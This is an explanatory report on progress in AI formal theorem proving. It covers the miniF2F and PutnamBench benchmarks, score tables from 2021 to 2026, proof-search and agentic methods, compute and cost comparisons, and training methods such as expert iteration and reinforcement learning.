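# Progress in AI formal theorem proving on miniF2F and PutnamBench

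## What miniF2F and PutnamBench test, and how scores rose

Formal theorem proving means writing a theorem and its proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. This is useful for AI research because nobody has to read thousands of machine-written proofs to find errors. Researchers have mostly measured progress on two collections of competition problems. miniF2F, from 2021, ranges from high-school exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. PutnamBench, from 2024, draws on the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, the main mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The first AI systems tested on each collection in Lean, the language that most such systems use, proved 29% of the miniF2F test problems and one PutnamBench problem. By the end of August 2026, AI systems had proved every problem in both collections.

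### What a formal proof looks like

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. Two examples are Lean and the older Isabelle. Each has a library of definitions and proved theorems written by its users. Lean's library is called Mathlib.

A proof begins with a formal statement, which gives every variable a type and spells out every hypothesis. The statement is followed by tactics, which are commands that each carry out one step or call an automatic solver. The proof assistant keeps a list of goals, which are the claims still to be proved. Once the list is empty, the kernel, a small core of the program, accepts or rejects the finished proof. A bad tactic wastes time, but it does not make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean also lets a user leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, but a proof that still contains one does not count.

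Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam is a good example because its proof is short. The task is to show that for any integers a, b ≥ 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. This was the only problem that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, solved in Lean when *PUTNAMBENCH* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark.

The Lean statement opens with `∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2`, which means "for all a and b of at least 2". Next, `∃ x y z : ℤ` means "there exist integers x, y and z". The four conditions after that, joined by `∧` ("and"), are that x, y and z are each greater than zero and that the equation holds. GPT-4's proof follows.

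1. `intro a ha b hb` fixes the two integers and gives the names `ha` and `hb` to the hypotheses that they are at least 2.
2. `use a - 1, b - 1, 1` proposes values for x, y and z.
3. `constructor` splits off the first of the four conditions, a − 1 > 0, and `linarith`, a solver for linear inequalities, derives it from a ≥ 2. The same pair of commands appears twice more, for y and for z.
4. `ring`, which proves identities by rearranging algebra, closes the last goal: (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 does equal ab.

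All the mathematical thought is in the second line. The rest is automation, and the model's job is to know which solver to call.

The one-line proof of a miniF2F problem shows the same division of labour. The problem is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. The proof in *MINIF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) calls `nlinarith`, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, and gives it three facts: a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The third is the useful one, since it rearranges to 2ab ≤ 2 when a² + b² = 2. The solver fails without such hints, so a language model, GPT-f, had to supply them. The same method solved 29.2% of the test problems in Lean but only 1.6% in Metamath, a proof assistant without tactics. Zheng, Han and Polu attribute the gap mainly to Lean's solvers.

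A language model's output varies from run to run, so researchers usually give a prover several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems it solves within k attempts. On PutnamBench, GPT-4 solved 1 of 640 problems at pass@10, finding the proof of B1 on its first attempt.

### The problems in miniF2F

miniF2F contains 488 formal statements in two halves of 244, one for validation and one for testing. Developers may tune and even train on the validation half; the scores that people quote come from the test half. Each half has the same mix: 20 IMO problems, 45 from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), 15 from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 130 from MATH, a collection of exercises graded by difficulty, and 34 that the benchmark's creators added from other material. More than half of the test is therefore exercises, some of them very easy.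 A program with no language model at all, which simply tried a fixed list of Lean tactics in order, solved 44 of the 244 test problems.

miniF2F consists mostly of algebra, number theory and inequalities, with almost no geometry or combinatorics. Zheng and colleagues chose problems that most proof assistants could express, and in 2021 the libraries had little on geometry or combinatorics. The first release covered Lean and Metamath in full, with partial versions for Isabelle and HOL Light. The Lean version was written for Lean 3, and volunteers later moved it to Lean 4, which is incompatible with Lean 3.

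The format also makes some problems easier than the originals. A proof assistant needs a definite claim to prove, so when a problem says "find all numbers such that...", miniF2F includes the answer in the statement and requires only a proof that it is correct. The miniF2F paper acknowledges that this is sometimes much easier.

### The problems in PutnamBench

The Putnam has two three-hour sessions of six problems each, in roughly rising order of difficulty, so B1, the first problem of the second session, tends to be among the easier ones. Even so, the median score is typically zero out of 120, according to a passage by the benchmark's creators in *Aleph prover* (2026), a results page from Logical Intelligence, which builds a prover.

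PutnamBench launched with 640 problems and later grew to 660 and then 672. The original release included every problem in Lean 4 and Isabelle, and 412 of them in Coq, a third widely used proof assistant. The problems require university mathematics, including limits, integrals, matrices, groups and rings. Tsoukalas and colleagues classified 253 as algebra, 226 as analysis and 107 as number theory, with some problems in more than one category. Geometry (68), combinatorics (26) and probability (9) are again scarce, though less so than in miniF2F. The team looked for existing formal proofs of Putnam problems and found none, so a model could not have memorized one at that time, though it could have been trained on solutions in English.

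About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench keeps that answer separate from the theorem, so a prover can be asked either to find the answer and prove it correct, or to prove an answer it is given, as in miniF2F. Being given the answer can make a problem much easier. For example, Problem B5 of 2008 asks for all continuously differentiable functions that send every rational number to a rational number with the same denominator. The answer is x + n and −x + n for integers n, and a prover given these functions doesn't have to find them.

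### The scores, year by year

Scores on miniF2F rose steadily for four years until provers had solved every problem. *Lyra* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a system built around GPT-4, had that year's leading result in Isabelle. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with specialized Lean models in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) and *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025). In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover missed only one problem, an algebra question from the 2007 IMO shortlist. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) solved that last problem, and a month later Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reached 100% on the validation half too.

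**miniF2F, test half (244 problems)**

| Date | System | Score | Budget per problem | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-f (Lean) | 29.2% | pass@8 | Zheng, Han and Polu |
| 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search (Lean) | 41.0% | 64 × 5,000 | Ren and colleagues |
| 2023 | Lyra (Isabelle) | 51.2% | 200 attempts, guided by human proofs in prose | Zheng, Wang and colleagues |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (Lean) | 63.5% | 32 × 6,400 | *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* |
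| 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview (Lean) | 80.7% | many attempts (see below) | Wizwand |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Lean) | 88.9% | pass@8192 | Ren and colleagues |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover (Lean) | 243 of 244 | – | Chung and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Goedel-Architect (Lean) | 244 of 244 | one run each for 242; extra runs guided by prose proofs for 2 | Chung and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 (Lean) | 100% | – | Mistral AI |

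PutnamBench scores stayed low for much longer than miniF2F scores, then rose quickly. In April 2025, DeepSeek's best model solved about 7% of the problems. By January 2026, Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover had solved more than 99%. Several of the counts between those dates come from *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects published benchmark results.

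**PutnamBench, Lean version**

| Date | System | Solved | Out of | Budget per problem | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 1 | 640 | pass@10 | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Goedel-Prover | 7 | 640–660 | pass@512 | Wizwand |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 or 47 | 658 | pass@1024 for the count of 47 | Ren and colleagues; Wizwand |
| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 640–660 | pass@184 | Wizwand; Chung and colleagues |
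| 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 | about 657 | 18 days on one H20 chip | Wizwand |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 | 660 | pass@1840 | Logical Intelligence; Chung and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 | 660 | 10 days on one H20 chip | Wizwand; Mistral AI |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 | 672 | three runs, limits of $100, $300 and $1,000 | Logical Intelligence |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 | 672 | the same limits, then up to $500 more for the last few | Logical Intelligence |

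The two counts for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 differ by a third of a percentage point. Its developers report 49, and it is unclear why the other count is lower. Aleph's perfect score includes 28 problems whose formal statements contained errors. Aleph proposed corrections, which the company checked and the benchmark's maintainers accepted.

### What the budgets mean

The budget columns use different units, so two rows can rarely be compared directly. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* sets out the usual conventions. For a model that writes whole proofs, the budget is the number of complete proofs it writes. A tree search builds a proof in stages and can return to an earlier point, and its budget is the number of searches times the number of model calls in each. HyperTree Proof Search's 64 × 5,000 therefore means up to 320,000 calls. GPT-f's pass@8 means eight attempts, but each attempt was a search with up to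 128 expansions of 16 tactics, for a total of up to 16,384 tactics. There is also no standard way to convert between a call that produces one tactic and a call that produces a page of reasoning followed by a full proof.

A score can be misleading if it is reported without the number of attempts allowed per problem. Wizwand's *formal theorem proving* page labels Kimina-Prover's 80.7% on miniF2F as a single-attempt result. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the same model solves about 53% with one attempt, so the higher figure almost certainly comes from many attempts.

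The k in pass@k is hard to interpret for newer systems, because an agentic prover calls the Lean compiler many times while it works on a proof, and all of this can count as one attempt. Goedel-Architect's pass@1 means one proof plan per problem, which the system may revise up to eight times on miniF2F and up to sixteen times on PutnamBench. In its August 2026 results, Logical Intelligence reports an average of 2,538 Lean checks per solved problem and a maximum of 37,061, with one launch per problem in each run. Dollars and chip-days are better units for such systems, though prices change and a company pays less to use its own hardware than a customer would.

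Some rows also reflect outside help or a different set of problems. Lyra solved 51.2% with prose proofs written by people and 47.9% with prose proofs written by GPT-4. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a corrected version of miniF2F. PutnamBench results also use different problem totals. Mistral AI ranks Leanstral 1.5 above Seed-Prover 1.5 because it solved seven more problems, but Leanstral's 587 of 672 (87.4%) is a slightly smaller share than Seed-Prover's 580 of 660 (87.9%).

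Gaps of a few points between neighbouring rows are therefore weak evidence about which system is better. But differences in how results are counted cannot explain the large changes, such as the rise from 49 solved problems to 462 within five months.

With both tests exhausted, attention has moved to harder Lean problems, and AI systems already solve most or all of some sets. In July 2026, Leanstral 1.5 solved 87% of FATE-H, a set of graduate-level algebra problems, but only 34% of the PhD-level FATE-X. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which has 100 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate courses, four systems had reached 100% by 29 October. The Lean project's own leaderboard, lean-eval, collects theorems that are mostly known but hard to formalize, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Joshua Zahl and Hong Wang proved in prose. The top entry had solved 45 problems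 at the start of June 2026, and by November Axiom Prover led with 264.

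## How provers search for a proof, and what extra computing buys

A language model seldom writes a correct formal proof on the first try, so provers make many attempts. Some attempt a single tactic at a time, some a whole proof, and some a plan that they keep revising. The choice affects how many problems they solve. With the same language model, Chung and colleagues solved 6.5% of a sample of PutnamBench problems by one method and 76% by another.

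### Searching one tactic at a time

In the earliest approach, the model takes one goal and proposes the next tactic. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, which works this way in Metamath. The search keeps a list of open goals, which at first contains only the theorem. It takes a goal from the list, samples 32 tactics from the model and tries each one in the proof assistant. A tactic that works replaces the goal with new subgoals, which join the list. The search repeats this up to 128 times, stopping early if nothing remains to prove.

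GPT-f uses best-first search, which always takes the most promising goal next. It scores each goal by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to the tactics leading to it. If the model gave one tactic a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.2, the resulting goal scores 0.1. Each step lowers the product, so the search tends to try shallow goals before deep ones. Polu and Sutskever therefore also trained the model to estimate whether it could prove a goal, and ranked goals by that estimate instead. After two rounds of retraining, their 700-million-parameter model proved 47.2% of a set of Metamath theorems with the estimate and 43.2% without it.

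Such a search is limited by the tactics it can choose from. The search with a fixed list of Lean tactics and no language model solved 44 miniF2F test problems after expanding only eight goals per problem. It solved no more when Zheng and colleagues allowed sixteen times as many expansions.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) adapts the tree search behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Unlike a move in a game, a tactic can split a goal into several subgoals, and the prover must prove all of them. Each round of the search therefore selects a partial proof, with a tactic for every subgoal already expanded, and then expands all the remaining subgoals together.

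The model also acts as a critic, estimating the chance of proving each goal. To score a tactic, the search multiplies the estimates for its subgoals, treating them as independent for simplicity. If a tactic leaves two subgoals with estimates of 0.5 and 0.1, it scores 0.05 for that round, so one unlikely subgoal is enough to give a tactic a low score. The tactic's value is its average score over all rounds, and the search weighs this value against the model's original preference when it next selects a tactic.

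HyperTree Proof Search proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 36.6% for a later version of GPT-f given as many attempts. The difference is not all due to the search, because Lample and colleagues also kept retraining the model on the proofs it found. In a narrower experiment on Metamath, removing only the critic lowered the share of test theorems proved from 57.4% to 52.2%.

### Writing whole proofs

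Tactic-by-tactic search needs a round trip between the model and the proof assistant at every step. In whole-proof generation, which the DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover models use, the model writes a complete proof, Lean checks it once, and the model starts again if the proof fails. This method is simple and easy to run in parallel, but one wrong line makes the whole attempt fail, even if every line before it is correct.

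DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 can save those lines with a tree search called RMaxTS. When Lean finds an error, the search cuts the proof off just before it and stores the intermediate states of the correct part in a tree. The search then picks a stored state, and the model writes the rest of the proof from there. Complete proofs are too rare to show which states deserve more attempts, so RMaxTS rewards any continuation that reaches a state not yet in the tree, which steers the search away from repeating the same partial proofs.

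### Sketching first, then filling the gaps

People often plan a proof in words before working out the details. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) describes an Isabelle prover that works in the same order. One of the paper's examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a.

1. A person or a language model drafts an ordinary proof. Here the draft completes the square: (a − 5/28)² is never negative, and multiplying it by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the claim follows.
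2. A language model turns the draft into a proof sketch. It writes each intermediate inequality as a formal claim and leaves a gap where the proof of that claim should go.
3. An automatic tool tries to fill every gap. Jiang and colleagues used eleven standard tactics and Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends a goal, along with hundreds of possibly useful facts, to external automatic provers.

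The third step alone solved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems. With sketches based on human drafts, the figure rose to 39.3%. Drafts from Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematics, did almost as well, at 38.9%. A draft doesn't have to be correct to lead to a useful sketch. The automatic tool contributed more than the drafts, since the system solved 34.0% of the problems without any draft but only 30.3% when the language model had to fill the gaps itself.

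Other Isabelle systems from the same period improved separate parts of this process. Thor (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined tactic-by-tactic search with Sledgehammer. Its language model handed over a goal whenever it predicted that Sledgehammer could finish it, so the model didn't have to choose among thousands of library facts. Thor solved 29.9% of miniF2F. LEGO-Prover (2023) added a growing library of lemmas that Isabelle had already checked, so that work on one problem could help with another, and solved 50.0% with human drafts and 100 attempts. Lyra repaired failed proofs by replacing a failing tactic with Sledgehammer or one of the eleven standard tactics, and by sending Isabelle's error messages to GPT-4, which rewrote the sketch. Zheng and colleagues report that Lyra solved 47.1%, also with human drafts and 100 attempts.

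LEGO-Prover's gain probably did not come from its library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the logs of its successful proofs. The system had produced more than 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them reached the prover in those final attempts. Only one appeared word for word in a second solution. In a follow-up experiment on 12 problems, the system solved only one fewer when each problem had its own library. Because that sample is small, the logs are the stronger evidence. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the benefit came from retrying lemmas that had failed.

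### Systems that revise their own plan

Draft, Sketch, and Prove abandons a sketch if any gap in it remains unproved. When a proof fails, agentic provers instead read Lean's error messages, look up theorems in Mathlib and change the proof.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes a proof as a series of lemmas followed by the main theorem. Lean can check each lemma separately, so the correct ones remain usable if another contains a mistake. If the model reaches its length limit, it summarizes what it has tried and starts again from the summary.

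Hilbert divides the work between a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons in prose, and a model specialized in Lean. Hilbert splits the theorem into subgoals, checks that together they imply the theorem, and tries to prove each one. If a subgoal is too hard, Hilbert splits it again, up to a fixed depth. Chung and colleagues argue that recursive splitting can waste effort because the system may keep subdividing a strategy that was wrong from the start.

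*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this. One model writes a prose proof, and a second turns it into a Lean sketch made of lemmas. An agentic prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch is revised. If it can do neither, the models write a prose proof and sketch for that lemma, and the process repeats up to four levels deep. If the problem is still unsolved, the search starts again with the lemmas proved so far as extra material. The agentic prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, and the full process solved 580, though with more compute.

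Goedel-Architect keeps its whole plan in a "blueprint", a graph of definitions and lemmas with arrows showing which lemmas each proof may use. The system tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel. For each failure, the prover reports whether the lemma seems false or just too hard. A model then rewrites the graph, correcting false lemmas and breaking up hard ones, while keeping finished proofs wherever it can.

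A Putnam problem from 1971 shows how this helps. The task is to show that if nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a nonnegative integer. The first blueprint relied on a lemma that every nondecreasing integer-valued function satisfying f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power function. The prover disproved the lemma with the function that is always zero, and the next blueprint added the missing condition, f(1) = 1. Across PutnamBench, the prover disproved at least one lemma on 292 of the 672 problems.

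To separate the method from the model, Chung and colleagues ran several methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, on the same 200 PutnamBench problems.

| Method | PutnamBench sample | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 attempts | 6.5% | 67.6% |
| One agent with Lean feedback and library search, 32 attempts | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Goedel-Architect | 76.0% | 99.2% |

Most of the improvement on PutnamBench came from giving the model tools. The blueprint added another 21.5 points and reduced computing, as the single agent needed several times as many tokens to reach a similar score. The blueprint made little difference on the easier miniF2F. Hilbert's method, with the same model, solved 83.6% of miniF2F in one run. The Goedel-Architect team ran this comparison using its own adaptation of Hilbert, so the results may favour Goedel-Architect.

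A good library search can replace many attempts when a problem depends on existing theorems. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 32 rounds of Lean feedback on the 100 graduate algebra problems of FATE-H. Without a search tool, Gemini solved 47. With a tool that follows the dependencies between Mathlib theorems, it solved 53 in eight rounds and 71 in 32, at 9% higher cost. On 30 advanced olympiad problems, the tool raised the number solved only from 8 to 10 and raised the cost by 88%.

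Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can also train its model further during a test. For a hard problem, it generates many variants, such as simpler versions and special cases, and trains on them by reinforcement learning while it looks for a proof of the original.

### Why extra attempts bring less and less

Suppose a prover has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Adding this up over all the problems i in a benchmark gives the expected number of solves:

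E(k) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

If a prover has probability pᵢ of solving problem i on each independent attempt, then after k attempts per problem, one more adds Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ to the expected number of problems solved. This gain shrinks as k grows because the prover has already solved most of the easy problems and has only a small chance of solving each hard one on a given attempt.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of solving if p = 0.01 | Chance of solving if p = 0.0001 |
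|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 99.997% | 9.7% |
| 8,192 | practically 100% | 55.9% |

On a benchmark with 100 problems of each kind, the prover would solve about 28 problems with 32 attempts per problem, 110 with 1,024, and 156 with 8,192. The first increase requires about 12 extra attempts per problem for each additional problem solved, and the second about 155.

However, the two gains are almost equal per doubling of the budget, at about 16 and 15 problems. As k passes 1/p, a prover goes from almost never solving a problem to almost always solving it. If a benchmark's difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, each doubling lets the prover solve a similar number of new problems, so the number solved rises in proportion to the logarithm of the budget until few hard problems are left.

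More attempts do not help on a problem with p = 0, as in the search with a fixed list of tactics. The formula understates what an agentic prover can do, because a lemma proved in one round can raise the chance of success in the next.

### The measured curves

When Polu and Sutskever raised GPT-f's attempts per Metamath theorem from 2 to 32, the share it proved rose from 42.9% to 56.5%. Each doubling added less than the one before: 4.4, 4.0, 2.8 and 2.5 percentage points.

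For Leanstral 1.5, Mistral AI kept the number of attempts at eight and let each attempt run longer. The last two columns below are calculated from its counts on the 672 PutnamBench problems.

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved | New solves per doubling | Share of unsolved problems solved per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | – | – |
| 200,000 | 244 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 million | 493 | 107 | 31% |
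| 4 million | 587 | 47 | 31% |

The gain per doubling falls by more than half at the end, mainly because fewer unsolved problems remain. Leanstral had only 179 problems left to solve at 1 million tokens, and each doubling still solved about the same share of those remaining.

Goedel-Architect solved 200 problems with its first blueprint and 508 after 16 revisions. Counting the first blueprint as one round, it solved about 75 more problems for each doubling of the number of rounds. The number of problems Seed-Prover 1.5 solved also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computing. It found most of its proofs within a few hours, but some took as long as 53 hours.

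### What each problem costs

The systems with the largest budgets do not have the best scores. The table gives average costs on PutnamBench. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and the H20 is an Nvidia chip.

| System | Score | Cost per problem | Who gives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 56.1% | about 500 TPU-days | Chen and colleagues (rival) |
| Seed-Prover | 50.4% | 18 H20-days | its developer |
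| Hilbert | 70.0% | about $244 | Chung and colleagues (rival) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | 10 H20-days | its developer |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, in dollars | 87.9% | $300 or more | Mistral AI (rival) |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $73.98 | its developer |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 87.4% | about $4 | its developer |
| Goedel-Architect | 75.6% | $0.44 | its developer |
| Goedel-Architect, guided by prose proofs | 88.8% | $1.65 per solved problem | its developer |

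The cost estimates for the rival systems are rough. Mistral AI's figure for Seed-Prover 1.5 implies a price of about $30 a day for one H20. The estimate for Hilbert is probably too low, since Chung and colleagues based it on a single run and counted only successful proofs, while Hilbert's 70.0% took many more attempts. Hilbert also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs much more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the more than 500-fold cost gap between Hilbert and Goedel-Architect reflects model prices as well as better planning.

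Aleph's cost per problem ranged from 9 cents to $1,468.74. Logical Intelligence includes failed runs in these costs, except for the 28 problems with corrected statements, where it leaves out everything spent before the correction. The full set cost $49,714. At about $4 per problem, Leanstral's run would have cost around $2,700, so Aleph's run cost roughly 18 times as much and solved 85 more problems.

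## How provers are trained: data, feedback and model size

Most of the provers in the tables above use a language model trained specifically to write Lean, but people have written very little Lean. The Stack, a large public collection of program code, holds over 700 gigabytes of Python but only 322 megabytes of Lean. Mathlib also has few competition-style exercises, since its contributors mostly write general theorems. Developers therefore had to find ways to generate training data by machine.

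### Making more of human proofs

Some early Lean models were trained on more of the mathematics and code that people had already written. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Llemma* by further training Code Llama, a general coding model from Meta, on 55 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical papers, web pages and code. About 1.5 billion of those tokens were formal mathematics. The version with 7 billion parameters (7B) proved 26.2% of the miniF2F test problems in Lean, compared with 20.5% for the original Code Llama 7B. A 34B version did no better, at 25.8%, though its extra training was only a quarter as long.

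A prover that is given only the current goal has to recall the name of every theorem it might need. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReProver, which looks theorems up instead. One model selects a few facts from Mathlib that seem relevant to the goal, and a second model uses them and the goal to generate the next tactic. For example, to prove that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n, it helps to find `mod_self`, the theorem that dividing n by n leaves no remainder.

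ReProver needed only five days of training on a single graphics chip. It proved 26.5% of miniF2F and 51.2% of a set of Mathlib theorems, compared with 47.6% of the Mathlib set without lookup. Lookup probably matters less for competition problems, as in the Gemini tests described above. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that its prover, a much later system, searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on FATE-H but only once or twice on Putnam problems.

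The InternLM step provers, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also wrote one tactic at a time, but their developers retrained them on proofs the models had found. InternLM2.5-StepProver reached 65.9% on miniF2F in 2024.

### Learning from proofs the model finds

Expert iteration means retraining a model on its own successful proofs. The model attempts many statements, the developers add the proofs that the kernel accepts to the training data, and the cycle repeats. People don't have to supply proofs, but they do have to supply statements of the right difficulty. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent at its own level, whereas a prover given only very hard theorems fails every time and has nothing to learn from.

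In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues tested at OpenAI whether retraining a model between rounds of proof attempts helps it prove harder statements. They used a program that generates inequalities by combining well-known ones to a chosen depth, from 0 to 6. Deeper combinations are harder to prove. They gave the model 5,600 of these inequalities without proofs. The model eventually proved six at depth 6 when it was retrained between rounds, but none without retraining, even after repeated attempts.

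To prepare the model for miniF2F, the team wrote 327 textbook and competition exercises in Lean by hand, and the model proved 100 of them. Its single-attempt score on the miniF2F test rose from 25.9% to 29.6%. Retraining on Mathlib statements alone raised the score only to 27.2%, so the inequalities and exercises account for most of the gain. The full process took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one Nvidia A100 chip.

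Writing formal statements by hand is slow, and language models can do it instead. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to translate 3,908 competition problems from English into Isabelle. Of the translations, 3,363 were well-formed. Thor, the Isabelle prover described above, proved 782 of these at first and 1,011 after one round of retraining.

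The translations were often wrong. Wu and colleagues checked a separate sample of 150 by hand and found only 38 that were perfect. For example, Codex translated "linear function" with a name it had made up. A mistranslated statement can still be useful for training, because any proof of it that Isabelle accepts is correct for the statement as written.

### The data loop at full scale

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) ran the same loop on a much larger scale. It used 869,659 problems collected from the web, mostly in algebra and number theory, and one 7B model for every step.

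1. **Translate.** The model turns each problem into a Lean statement. It could hardly do this at first, so the team trained it on Mathlib statements that GPT-4 had put into English.
2. **Filter.** The model grades each statement, and the team discards those with the two lowest grades. The model also tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. One translation assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z. Anything follows from a false assumption like that, so a proof would be worthless. This step left 712,073 statements.
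3. **Prove or disprove.** At least 20% of the remaining statements were still false. The model therefore searches for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and stops when it finds either.
4. **Retrain.** The proofs that Lean accepts, including those of negations, become training data. The improved model then starts again from the first step.

The table compares the gains from these three projects. Their budgets per problem differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

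| Prover | Formal statements | miniF2F test score as training proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues (Lean) | about 31,000, including 25,000 from Mathlib | 25.9% → 29.6% over eight rounds |
| Wu and colleagues (Isabelle) | 3,363 | 29.9% → 34.0% → 35.2% |
| Xin and colleagues (Lean) | 712,073 | 34.0% → 39.3% → 41.4% → 45.1% → 46.3% |

In the two projects that report a score for each round, the last round added 1.2 percentage points. Adding more data also brought smaller and smaller gains. Xin and colleagues' model solved 24.2% of the test problems when trained on 1,000 examples, 37.7% with 100,000 and 40.2% with all 8 million. Training on proofs of statements graded as high quality gave 42.6%, compared with 38.1% for the same amount of data from statements graded as low quality.

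Goedel-Prover, led by researchers at Princeton, scaled up the loop in early 2025, with 1.64 million formal statements and proofs of more than 800,000 of them. It used the same base model as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 but no reinforcement learning. It scored 57.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which used reinforcement learning. In that case, more and better data helped more than a more elaborate training method.

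Newer pipelines also use failed proof attempts. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, translated 852,641 problems and got verified proofs for 28% of them. They sorted the failures by the kind of error Lean reported, such as a solver that failed or a theorem name that doesn't exist. A language model then wrote easier versions of the failed problems, each focused on the step that had gone wrong. Of these, 79% yielded a verified proof, roughly doubling the number of proofs available at that stage.

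To save computation, Leang and colleagues stopped verifying every proof in Lean for the last stage of training. Their model wrote proofs for variants of earlier statements, and the team checked only that each proof addressed the right statement. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000, so roughly one in eight of these training proofs was wrong.

### Rewarding proofs that Lean accepts

Expert iteration trains the model on successful proofs and ignores most failures. Reinforcement learning uses both, making the model more likely to write what earned a high reward and less likely to write what earned a low one. For a prover, the reward can simply be whether Lean accepts the proof.

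DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 uses a method known as group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, the method gives it the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the two successes and away from the six failures.

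If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The choice of problems therefore matters as much here as in expert iteration. Leang and colleagues kept only problems on which one to five of eight attempts succeeded. The Seed-Prover 1.5 team likewise removed problems that their model proved easily or could not prove at all.

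Other developers changed what the model writes before it is rewarded. Earlier whole-proof models mostly wrote short proofs that relied on solvers such as `nlinarith`. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) note in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that Goedel-Prover's longest proof on miniF2F had about ten lines. Kimina-Prover, built by the Numina project and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reasons at length in prose mixed with pieces of Lean, then assembles the full proof. During reinforcement learning, it is rewarded when the final proof passes. Its proofs can run to a few hundred lines.

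In reinforcement learning, rewards are especially rare for long proofs because the model almost never completes one. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues used a large general model, DeepSeek-V3, to write a plan in prose and split each hard theorem into subgoals in Lean. A 7B prover then proved the subgoals one at a time. Once it had proved them all, the team joined the subgoal proofs into a full proof and paired it with the plan. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on these examples before reinforcement learning began, and also used the subgoals as easier training problems.

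Goedel-Prover-V2 trains on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty, so that it usually has some it can only just solve. It also learns to correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. With 32 attempts per problem, correction raised the 32B model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4%, and the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57. However, an attempt with correction can include two revisions, so these gains also reflect more computation per attempt.

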